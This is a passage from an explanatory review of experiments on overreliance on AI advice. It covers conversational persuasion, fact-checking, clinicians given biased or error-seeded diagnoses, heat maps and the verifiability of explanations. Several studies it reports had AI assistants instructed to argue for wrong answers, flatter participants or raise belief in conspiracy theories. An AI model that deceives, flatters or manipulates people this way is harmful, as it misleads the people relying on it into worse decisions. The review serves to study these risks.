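The 25-point difference may not be due to argument alone. A conversation also includes flattery, friendly talk and replies to a person's own doubts, and no group read a fixed written argument, which would have helped separate their effect from that of the arguments. The researchers also told people who had conversations to expect "an advisor", but told the others to expect a hint from "an experimental AI assistant", which may have sounded less trustworthy.

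Because the advice on the last question was always wrong, that question can't show whether conversation affects discernment. The first four questions can, since the helpful assistant was right on them and the unhelpful one wrong. These are the results for people without feedback, when the assistant disagreed with them:

| | Conversation | Bare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right answers | 81% | 25% |
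| Adopted wrong answers | 48% | 32% |

Conversation made people 56 percentage points more likely to adopt a right answer and 16 points more likely to adopt a wrong one. In signal-detection terms, people became much better at telling right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity, d′, rose from about −0.2 to 0.9) and more willing to agree (response bias, c, fell from about 0.6 to −0.4). At these rates, conversation would make people more accurate if the assistant was right in more than about 22% of its disagreements with them.

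This analysis was exploratory, and each person saw either only right answers or only wrong ones, so the assistant's record may have contributed to the difference. Still, the result is some of the strongest evidence that an AI's arguments can help people recognise when it is right, although the experiment is better known for showing how far those arguments can mislead.

### Trust that people gain

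Jones and colleagues conclude that people trust AI assistants from the start and that trust is "lost rather than gained". The first two experiments fit this account. Feedback lowered the unhelpful assistant's success rate from 89% to 61% and hardly changed the helpful assistant's. But the helpful assistant succeeded with 90% of people without feedback, so its rate had little room to rise.

In Experiment 3, trust had more room to rise, and it did. After conversations with a helpful assistant, 67% of people with feedback gave up their correct answer, compared with 38% of those without it. The paper does not test this 29-point difference, but with roughly 50 people in each group, chance would rarely produce one that large. The increase is about as large as the 27-point drop that feedback caused for the unhelpful assistant.

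Feedback therefore leads to worse decisions when a reliable assistant makes a rare mistake. Two thirds of the people who had watched the assistant be right four times gave up a correct answer they had felt almost certain of when it argued for a wrong one. Following an advisor with a perfect record is usually sensible, but the experiment measured only cases in which the advice was wrong.

A good record also helped the bare answers, which succeeded with 25% of people after a helpful record and 6% after an unhelpful one. This effect is smaller in percentage points than the one for conversations, but success started from a much lower level, and the two effects did not differ significantly in a test comparing odds (p = 0.57). The difference in the effects on confidence was just significant (p = 0.049). People may therefore trust an assistant's answer much as they would a thermometer reading, if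 it has been accurate before, without forming any special bond in conversation.

### Human advisors

Experiment 4 replaced the assistant with another person for some participants. The researchers recruited American adults online, and 263 of them made decisions while others acted as advisors. The AI was now GPT-5. Everyone received feedback, and advisors had either a helpful or a mixed record. The last question was one that people had answered confidently, and the advisor was right about half the time.

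Across all five conversations, people chose the AI's assigned answer 83% of the time and a human advisor's 65% of the time (p < 0.001). On the last question, a helpful record raised the AI's success from 55% to 90%. Human advisors succeeded 51% of the time with a helpful record and 45% with a mixed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This result doesn't show that people give human experts no credit for being right, because the advisors were ordinary participants. They had to defend an assigned answer, which contradicted their own first answer 48% of the time. When the assigned answer was right, they still made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that helium "makes it defy gravity" to explain how a balloon moves in an accelerating car. As in the bird experiment, a bad explanation may have led people to doubt correct advice.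 The researchers suggest that such explanations cancelled out the benefit of a good record.

Participants did not know whether their advisor was a person or a machine, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 guessed correctly that it was an AI. Its messages were about four times as long as those of human advisors.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success. Quiz takers could chat with either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the persuader argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a human. Lack of effort by human advisors therefore doesn't fully explain the AI's advantage over lay people.

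### When true claims have an advantage

In the first two experiments, the assistant was no more persuasive on the last question when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a false answer. In Experiment 1, it persuaded 76% of people when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiments therefore didn't show that true claims are easier to defend, as they might be because false ones are more likely to lead to contradictions. Such an advantage would give people some protection from a misleading assistant even without feedback.

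True answers did have an advantage in Experiment 4, where people felt sure of their answers. Human advisors succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones (p = 0.001). GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, which is weaker evidence of an advantage (p = 0.06).

Jones and colleagues then combined 677 conversations, drawn from all four experiments, in which an AI disagreed with the person and its earlier record did not determine whether it was right. The AI succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones (p = 0.01). This advantage was larger when people had been more confident, rising from about one percentage point at a confidence of 50 out of 100 to about 17 at 90.

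Nearly all of this came from people who had initially been right. As confidence rose from 50 to 90, the AI's estimated success fell from 82% to 60% with these people, but only from 83% to 77% with people who had been wrong. Confidence seems to protect people mainly when they know something that supports it, and those who are confidently wrong can still change their minds when they hear a good argument.

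This protection is limited. Participants gave only 21% of their first answers with a confidence of 90 or more, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know. The advantage was absent when people in Experiment 3 saw answers without reasoning, which suggests that they need to see the reasoning to find fault with it.

Some false answers were too hard for the AI to defend. One question asked when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills it on day 10. The correct answer is day 9, and assistants that had to argue for day 5 gave up in 54% of their conversations. Across all questions, the AI abandoned a false answer 8% of the time and a true one only once in 1,467 conversations. Without the conversations in which it gave up, the overall advantage for true answers is just short of significance (p = 0.053),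 but the link with confidence remains.

Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their quiz takers were right 70% of the time on their own, so they knew more about the questions than the students did. Claude raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15 when it argued for wrong ones. But most people started out right, so false arguments could change more answers. Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and turned about 22% of those that would have been right into wrong ones. Quiz takers also followed its wrong advice less often as the ten questions went on, by 1.6 percentage points per question, while they followed its right advice about as often throughout. They earned money for correct answers, which may have made them more alert than the students.

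Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it could lower it, which also fits because their participants were undecided. When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11 points, compared with 13 without that instruction, but it raised belief by fewer than five points, compared with 12.

That remaining rise shows that people can draw a false conclusion from mostly true statements, for example when the AI picks suggestive facts and leaves out their context. In the versions without this rule, a correction straight after the conversation left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. Explicit feedback therefore helps with beliefs about conspiracies as well as with physics puzzles.

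### Mistaken or deceptive

After their last conversation, participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments rated, from 1 to 7, two explanations for anything the advisor had got wrong. One was that it had made errors or had incorrect information. The other, which was true, was that someone had instructed it to argue for an incorrect answer. In Experiment 1, people who had talked to the unhelpful assistant rated the two almost equally, at 5.7 and 5.9, so they knew it was unreliable but could not tell whether it was mistaken or following instructions.

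The researchers warn that people may therefore mistake an AI that works against them for one that is merely incompetent. The ratings only partly support this. No group talked to an assistant that made honest mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether people would have rated one differently. In Experiment 3, people who had conversations without feedback did rate the unhelpful assistant as more deceptive than the helpful one (p < 0.001), which suggests they noticed something.

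The researchers also found that when the AI disagreed with someone and flattered them in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about two and a half times as high. This is a correlation, and the AI may have flattered people who already seemed willing to agree. People who said they enjoy effortful thinking resisted somewhat better, but self-rated experts in physics, logic or probability did not. Danry and colleagues had found no clear benefit from reflection in their experiment with news headlines.

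### A month of fact-checking with an AI

These experiments ended minutes after the last conversation. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for four weeks to find out whether conversations with an AI teach them to recognise false news on their own. Unlike the unhelpful assistant, the one in this study, based on GPT-4o with web search, tried to persuade people of the right verdict. The researchers had already removed the items it got wrong.

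Participants took part in three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they first judged four news headlines with pictures, two real and two generated by AI. They then discussed each one with the assistant and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

The conversations raised accuracy on the items they covered by an average of 21 percentage points, but they did not make people better at the task. Accuracy at the start of a session, before any help, was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, though this difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7). Accuracy on the new items at the end of a session fell by 15.3 points over the month (p < 0.001). The whole decline came from fake items, and people recognised real ones as well as before.

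The evidence that people didn't improve is stronger than the evidence that they got worse. Rani and colleagues write that AI may "ultimately degrade" people's ability to detect misinformation, but no group in their study did the same tasks without an AI. The fall of 15.3 points is less than two thirds of an item per person. The researchers divided 49 items among the three sessions, so the later fakes may have been harder to spot. People may also have become tired or bored by the end of a 40-minute session, particularly the third time. If they had lost a skill for good, their accuracy at the start of the next session should have fallen about as much, but it didn't.

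People's impressions of what they had learned were unreliable. Eighteen of the 67 began the month sceptical of the AI and ended it more confident in what it had taught them. One said in the first session that the AI had taught them nothing, and in the last session that it had taught them to check several credible sources.

The way the AI talks to people may affect how well they judge fake items. When it asked guiding questions, people tended to judge these items slightly worse during the conversation but better alone afterwards (correlations of −0.18 and 0.29). The first correlation is not significant, the second is only just significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, so chance could have produced both. Showing that questions teach people more than answers would require an experiment that assigns the strategies at random, which the researchers did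 not do.

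## Clinicians given wrong or biased diagnostic advice

Most participants in the experiments so far knew little about the questions they were answering, so they had few ways to spot a bad explanation. Experts in the bird experiment still gave up right answers when the AI disagreed with them, but they were hobbyists identifying difficult photographs. Medical studies give a better test of whether professional knowledge protects people from bad advice, because clinicians diagnose patients regularly and can compare an AI's advice with what they already know.

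### Biased models and respiratory failure

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop supplying enough oxygen or clearing enough carbon dioxide. Each description included symptoms, a physical examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting obstruction of the airways) each were to be a cause, and a patient could have more than one cause.

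Each participant diagnosed two patients without AI and six with an AI's predictions. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six patients and, for the other three, from models the researchers had deliberately biased to make errors on whole groups of patients. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the study's registry entry, lists three biased models, one for each disease.

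The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the AI's predictions and the other 231 to see the predictions alone. Anyone who read the heat maps correctly could see the bias. The maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Low bone density is common at that age and doesn't explain why someone can't breathe.

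According to The Hospitalist, accuracy was the share of all diagnostic judgements that were correct. Without AI, it was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how it changed with each kind of advice, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

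Biased predictions therefore lowered accuracy to about 62%, or 64% with heat maps. Each clinician made three judgements for each of the three patients, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one more wrong judgement out of nine.

The heat maps did not measurably change this harm. Accuracy with biased predictions was 2.3 points higher with heat maps than without, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heat maps could therefore have undone up to almost two thirds of the harm or added up to about a quarter to it, but they did not undo all of it.

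The results also show no sign that heat maps made both correct and incorrect advice more persuasive. If they had, heat maps should have raised accuracy with the standard model and lowered it with the biased ones. Accuracy was slightly higher with heat maps in both cases, but either difference could be due to chance.

Biased predictions harmed clinicians' diagnoses much more than standard predictions helped them. On these averages, clinicians would do worse with predictions without heat maps than with no AI if more than about one patient in five belonged to a group on which the model was biased.

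### Why a faithful heat map can tell a doctor little

The biased models' heat maps accurately marked what the models had used. Sarah Jabbour told the University of Michigan the problem was that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates, which takes several steps.

To interpret a heat map, a clinician has to know that the colours mark what influenced the model, which may not be where the disease is. They also have to work out which feature the model was responding to, because the heat map shows only a location. On a chest X-ray, the ribs lie in front of the lungs, so colour over a rib could mean that the model was responding to thin bone or to cloudy lung tissue behind it. A clinician who assumes it was the lung tissue will not notice if the model was relying on the bone.

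A clinician who does recognise that the model used bone density still doesn't know the diagnosis, because an 82-year-old may have pneumonia even if the model predicted it for a bad reason. The heat map only justifies ignoring the prediction, which would leave clinicians with their own judgement, which was 73% accurate. That would have been a large improvement here, but they would have to set aside a prediction that may already have influenced how they read the X-ray.

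A heat map can also mislead when it highlights the right part of the lung. The model may have detected a real abnormality but mistaken one disease for another, and the highlighting would look the same as if the diagnosis were right. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of AI in ultrasound and related tests, cautions that a plausible heat map neither shows that a model's reasoning was faithful nor prevents overreliance.

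Heat maps have added little in other medical studies too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Everyone went through the three conditions in that order, so practice may have contributed to it.

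In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, people reading X-rays saw the AI's heat map before its diagnosis. Their accuracy generally fell after they saw the heat map and recovered once they saw the diagnosis with the AI's confidence as a percentage. They apparently guessed what the highlighting meant, sometimes wrongly. This tested heat maps as hints, since they did not yet know what advice the highlighting was meant to explain.

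### Marked regions and example X-rays

Explanations that point to part of an image may work better if they mark a finding a doctor can recognise. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and other institutions tested this in an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024. They recruited 220 US physicians, 132 in radiology and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training.

Each physician read eight chest X-rays. After looking at the image and a short clinical note, they saw a diagnosis from "ChestAId", a fictional AI that the researchers described as comparable to experts. They could accept the diagnosis, edit it or replace it. The diagnosis was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Each diagnosis came with a randomly chosen confidence level between 65% and 94%.

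About half the physicians saw a box drawn around the region that supposedly supported the diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition from another patient, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. Three radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation. No working model was involved, so neither could show how an AI had actually reached the diagnosis.

| | Box around a region | Example X-ray |
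|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Boxes raised accuracy when the AI was right (p < 0.001). When it was wrong, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.39), but each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses. The margin of error on that difference is roughly eight points either way, so boxes could have moderately reduced accuracy without the experiment detecting it.

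Boxes had the largest advantage over examples for findings that were easy to miss. When the AI correctly reported a rib fracture, 64% of physicians with a box gave the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those with an example. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. A box shows the physician which rib to check for a break, which an example from another patient can't do.

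The researchers also measured "simple trust", their term for how quickly physicians moved towards or away from the AI's diagnosis. Physicians who saw boxes sided with the AI faster, both when it was right (p < 0.001) and when it was wrong (p = 0.03). The researchers interpret this as reliance without verification and warn that boxes may increase overreliance.

Speed alone can't establish that, because checking one marked spot takes less time than comparing two whole images, so physicians who verified every box would also have been quicker. Faster agreement with wrong advice is more worrying, because it means that any check they made often failed. Still, accuracy on wrong advice was about equally poor with the slower explanation.

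Every group saw an explanation with the diagnosis, so the experiment can't show whether either of the two explanations was better than none. No one diagnosed the X-rays without AI, either. Accuracy was low when the advice was wrong, which suggests strong overreliance, since most physicians diagnosed the same X-rays correctly when the advice was right. But some of them would have made mistakes without AI.

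### Errors from a language model

Unlike a heat map, a language model can name the finding behind its diagnosis. Two recent randomised trials gave physicians language model advice that contained errors, but neither tested whether explanations affected how physicians responded to the errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

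Three other physicians, who did not know each participant's group, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

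These averages cover all six patients, including three whose cases came with error-free advice. If the errors did not affect scores on those three cases, the score on the other three fell by about 28 points. That is a large effect for advice that participants did not have to read. Roughly 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial varied whether the advice was right but not whether it came with an explanation, so it measures overreliance rather than the effect of explanations. On the three altered cases, one group received wrong advice and the other received right advice. Because no group worked without AI, the gap between their scores combines the harm of wrong advice with any benefit of right advice. Physicians working alone might have scored somewhere in between.

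A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning. In it, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six patients and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average assessment of three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

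Both groups saw the same errors, so this trial measures how much the warning helped. The warning showed which recommendations to doubt without giving medical reasons, much like the confidence score in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure.

### Citations and well-written reasons

Two studies do compare physicians' responses to better and worse support for a language model's answer, although neither assigned that support at random.

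In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Three physicians judged whether the citations for each of the model's answers supported it. The table shows how often participants switched from their own answer to the model's, depending on that judgement.

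| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 34% | 77% |
| Abandoned a right answer when the advice was wrong | 8% | 65% |

Physicians were far more willing to follow answers with supporting citations, but they were also worse at telling right advice from wrong. The gap between the two rows shrank from 26 points to 12. Sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.0 to 0.35 in a rough signal-detection estimate, so greater willingness to agree doesn't explain the whole change.

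The citations may not have caused this. The answers with and without supporting citations were to different questions, and a wrong answer that the medical literature seems to support is probably more plausible to begin with. Kim and colleagues showed lay people the same answers with or without links to sources, and found that those who saw the links accepted fewer wrong answers. A similar experiment with physicians would show whether citations mislead them or tend to accompany the errors that are hardest to catch.

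The second study has the same limitation. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that Jiyoung Song and colleagues in Seoul had ten readers diagnose 100 chest images with help from OpenAI models. GPT-5, given radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o, given the images themselves, was right 27% of the time. The researchers rated the quality of the reasons the models gave.

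Better reasons were associated with 71% higher odds of accepting wrong suggestions (odds ratio 1.71, p < 0.001) and about 27% higher odds of accepting right ones (odds ratio for rejection 0.79, p = 0.005).

In one case, a patient had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, describing a well-defined nodule that extended across the pleura and the space between the ribs and showed up strongly on the scan. Its reasons scored four out of five for quality, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. Such a description can be accurate and still fail to distinguish the two tumours. The readers may also have found synovial sarcoma plausible without the model's reasons, so the odds ratios can't isolate the effect of those reasons.

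Reasons don't always have this effect on doctors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned radiologists to different formats and found that step-by-step explanations improved their diagnoses.

### Specialists and less experienced clinicians

Song's team found that readers with more expertise had about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). Confidence in their own answer lowered those odds by less (0.80). Expertise also doubled the odds of "adequate interaction" with the model (2.06), which suggests that the experts were more discerning and not just more sceptical. But the study had only ten readers, so a few of them could account for much of this.

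The Johns Hopkins experiment had similar results. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, while other physicians rated it only 0.39 points more useful. When the advice was correct, boxes helped non-radiologists more than examples did only if the AI expressed high confidence, and helped radiologists more only if it expressed low confidence. The researchers suggest that non-specialists were swayed by boxes shown with high confidence and that specialists distrusted examples shown with low confidence. But the researchers had also drawn the boxes more precisely and chosen clearer examples when confidence was high, so the stated confidence may not explain the pattern.

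Expertise doesn't fully protect clinicians from following wrong advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* describes an earlier X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues in which sizeable groups of both radiologists and less specialised physicians repeatedly followed wrong advice. In the paper's own vignette study, a pilot with mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists followed right advice more than wrong advice and mostly kept to their own judgement. The tasks were different, so the contrast can't be attributed to expertise alone.

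Less experienced clinicians also have more to gain when the advice is right. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's list of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased output greatly reduced the gains.

Physicians can also fail to use good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those without it (p = 0.60). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

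## When explanations help people reject wrong advice

Many experiments so far suggest that explanations make people agree with an AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. A common psychological account is that people mostly rely on quick rules of thumb, so they take an explanation as a sign of competence and seldom examine its content. If this account is right, explanations will always tend to mislead.

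In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) object that people don't accept all automated advice unchecked. They rarely use a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss, and they overrule a virtual assistant that has misunderstood them. On this view, people who accept advice unchecked have decided, perhaps without noticing, that checking isn't worth the effort. An explanation that makes checking easy enough should therefore help them reject wrong advice.

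### The cost of checking a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes. Each maze had one start and four exits, only one of which could be reached. A simulated AI named an exit and, for some people, also drew a route to it. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. People who saw the AI's answer with a route could check it by tracing the route to see whether it crossed a wall, while the others had to explore the dead ends themselves.

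A made-up example shows how much time this saves. Suppose a large maze takes 60 seconds to solve, while following a line through it takes 10. Assume also that the AI is right on 80% of mazes and people on 84%, roughly the rates in the experiments, and that people who follow the line never overlook a wall.

| | Seconds per maze | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the AI | 0 | 80% |
| Solve every maze alone | 60 | 84% |
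| Follow the line, and solve the maze only if it hits a wall | 22 | 97% |

Checking takes an average of 22 seconds per maze, because following the line takes ten seconds and the one maze in five where it hits a wall takes another 60 to solve. This is faster and more accurate than working alone. But it is slower than copying, and each extra correct answer takes about two minutes of work. Someone who earns a cent per correct answer may not bother to check, while someone who earns 50 cents probably will.

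The time saving disappears if the maze is easy or the explanation is hard to follow. If solving a small maze takes five seconds and following the line takes four, checking first saves nothing. If the AI describes its route through the large maze in words ("left, up, right, up") and matching the words to the picture takes 50 seconds, checking takes longer on average than solving the maze.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe the choice between accepting advice and working alone with a formula. A person who wants to earn the most for the least effort accepts the advice if

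P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

P(AI) is the probability that the AI is right, and P(H) is the probability that the person would be right alone. The reward for a correct answer is γ, the penalty for a wrong one is β, and λ is the cost of the effort in the same units. Suppose a correct answer earns six pence, a wrong one carries no penalty, and the person would pay a penny to avoid the effort. The last term is then 1/6, or 17 percentage points, so someone who would be right 90% of the time alone accepts advice that is right only 75% of the time, overrelying on the AI despite knowing exactly how often it is right. Raising the reward to 60 pence reduces the 17 points to less than two.

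### Five experiments on effort and reward

Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited 731 people for five studies, some of which shared participants. The AI was right on 80% of the mazes in most of the studies, and people got no feedback on their answers after the training phase.

The first study gave 340 people either the AI's answer alone or the answer with a drawn line. On the hardest mazes, with 50 squares to a side, the line reduced overreliance by an estimated 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). This figure appears to be in log-odds, which would mean that the line cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by more than 80%. In an exploratory analysis, accuracy also rose. The line had no clear effect on easy mazes (0.16, from −1.68 to 2.17) or on medium mazes (0.92, from −0.31 to 2.08), where the researchers had predicted one.

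This is good evidence that the line helped on hard mazes, but weaker evidence that it helped more on hard mazes than on easy ones. The interval for easy mazes is wide enough to include the whole effect found on hard ones. People also accepted far fewer wrong answers on easy mazes to begin with, which left little room for an explanation to help.

The second study is more persuasive because it made the explanation harder to check without changing the information in it. Another 170 people read the route in words. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the same route as a line, on both medium and hard mazes. An exploratory comparison found no difference in overreliance between people given the written route and people given only the answer. If any explanation makes people more trusting, the written route should have increased overreliance, but it had no measurable effect.

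In a small third study, the line turned blue after it passed through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. However, a program that can colour the line this way can already detect that the answer is wrong, so it could withhold the answer instead.

The last two studies varied payment. In the first, 114 people working on hard mazes overrelied on the AI less when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the second, 76 people chose between a fixed payment for working with the AI's answer alone and a smaller payment for working with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the smaller payment after each choice to find out how much people would give up for the explanation. On medium mazes, people gave up about two cents more per maze for an explanation drawn as a line than for one written as a route.

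*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* criticises research of this kind for not asking people for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice. Without that answer, agreement by chance can be counted as overreliance. For example, someone who guesses in a maze with four exits will agree with a wrong AI a quarter of the time. This affects the measured level of overreliance more than the comparison between randomly assigned groups. The paper's own study asked its 274 participants for a first answer and found that reliance was no better with highlighted features, similar examples or both than with advice alone.

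Every wrong answer in the mazes came with a visible error, which is true of few other tasks. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately chose such "perfect" explanations and acknowledge that real systems don't provide them. When a misleading explanation contains only true statements, people have no such error to find.

### The argument from verifiability

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this property explains most of the conflicting results in the field. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

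1. To score higher than both the AI and their own unaided judgement, people have to accept the AI's answer in some cases and reject it in others, and mostly choose the right cases.
2. To choose well, they have to find out whether the answer in front of them is correct.
3. An explanation helps with this only if it makes checking the answer cheaper than solving the problem.
4. Most explanations show what influenced the AI, which seldom settles whether its answer is correct. In many tasks, such as predicting whether someone will reoffend, nobody can check the answer at the time.

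The paper concludes that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together make better decisions than either would alone. Its argument also implies that an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's reasoning matters little for a single decision, because a made-up justification that lets the person check the advice is more useful than an accurate account that doesn't.

The third premise is a matter of degree. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can help without proving anything, for example by drawing 90% of the route through a maze. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because nobody has said how much easier an explanation must make checking.

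Fok and Weld support the theory with 29 results from earlier experiments. By their classification, the explanations allowed verification in five cases, and all five showed complementary performance. In the other 24, people either failed to achieve it or, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, achieved it without any clear contribution from the explanations. All 29 results fit the theory, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, and they put written arguments in both groups. The theory can therefore accommodate past results, but the list doesn't show that it can predict new ones.

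One of their examples fits the theory well. An AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, so the reader has to check only that sentence. Highlighting helps much less with a film review, or with a book review like the one from Bansal and colleagues that ended negatively.

If the maze task is changed slightly, the same kind of explanation may no longer let people verify the AI's answer. Suppose several exits are open and the AI has to name the nearest. A line to that exit proves that a route exists, but not that the other routes are longer. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation wouldn't produce complementary performance, while one that drew the shortest route to every exit would. They did not test the prediction.

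### Heat maps in a factory and on X-rays

Heat maps are harder to reconcile with the theory. Fok and Weld classify them as explanations that don't allow verification, but heat maps improved experts' work in two experiments in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*.

In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. They saw each picture next to a picture of a faultless board, along with the AI's quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers also saw a heat map of where the defect might be. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. They all saw a similar score, and some also saw a heat map. None of the participants in either experiment learned how accurate the AI was.

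| | Factory, score alone | Factory, heat map | X-rays, score alone | X-rays, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Followed wrong predictions | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.61 | 4.06 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.45 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faulty and faultless items, so someone can't score well by approving everything. The last two rows are rough estimates based on the averages above them.

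The heat maps clearly improved discernment in the factory. Workers who saw them followed more correct predictions and fewer wrong ones, and took no longer. About 73% of these workers beat the AI's score of 95.6%. The main weakness is that the AI's reported accuracy implies only five errors in 200 pictures. The difference on wrong predictions (p = 0.007) is therefore only about half a picture per worker, and may depend on those boards.

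The radiologists also became more accurate with heat maps, but mostly, it seems, because they were more willing to agree with the AI, which was right on about 45 of the 50 X-rays. They followed more of its right predictions, but also slightly more of its wrong ones. The researchers had predicted that heat maps would help experts overrule the AI's mistakes, but this happened only in the factory. They give no significance test for the radiologists' increase in following wrong predictions, which again is based on about five AI errors.

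The theory can explain the difference between the two groups after the fact. A factory worker can easily check the highlighted component against the same component on the faultless board. A radiologist has no such reference and still has to decide whether the highlighted shadow is a lesion. If this is right, whether people can verify an explanation depends on the task and on what else they can see, so the type of explanation alone doesn't determine it.

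Jabbour and colleagues found a smaller gain from heat maps on chest X-rays, about 1.5 points with their standard model. The newer paper suggests that the deliberately biased predictions in that experiment lowered clinicians' trust. The task also differed, because those clinicians had to name the cause of respiratory failure, not just find an abnormality.

### Better explanations of law-exam questions

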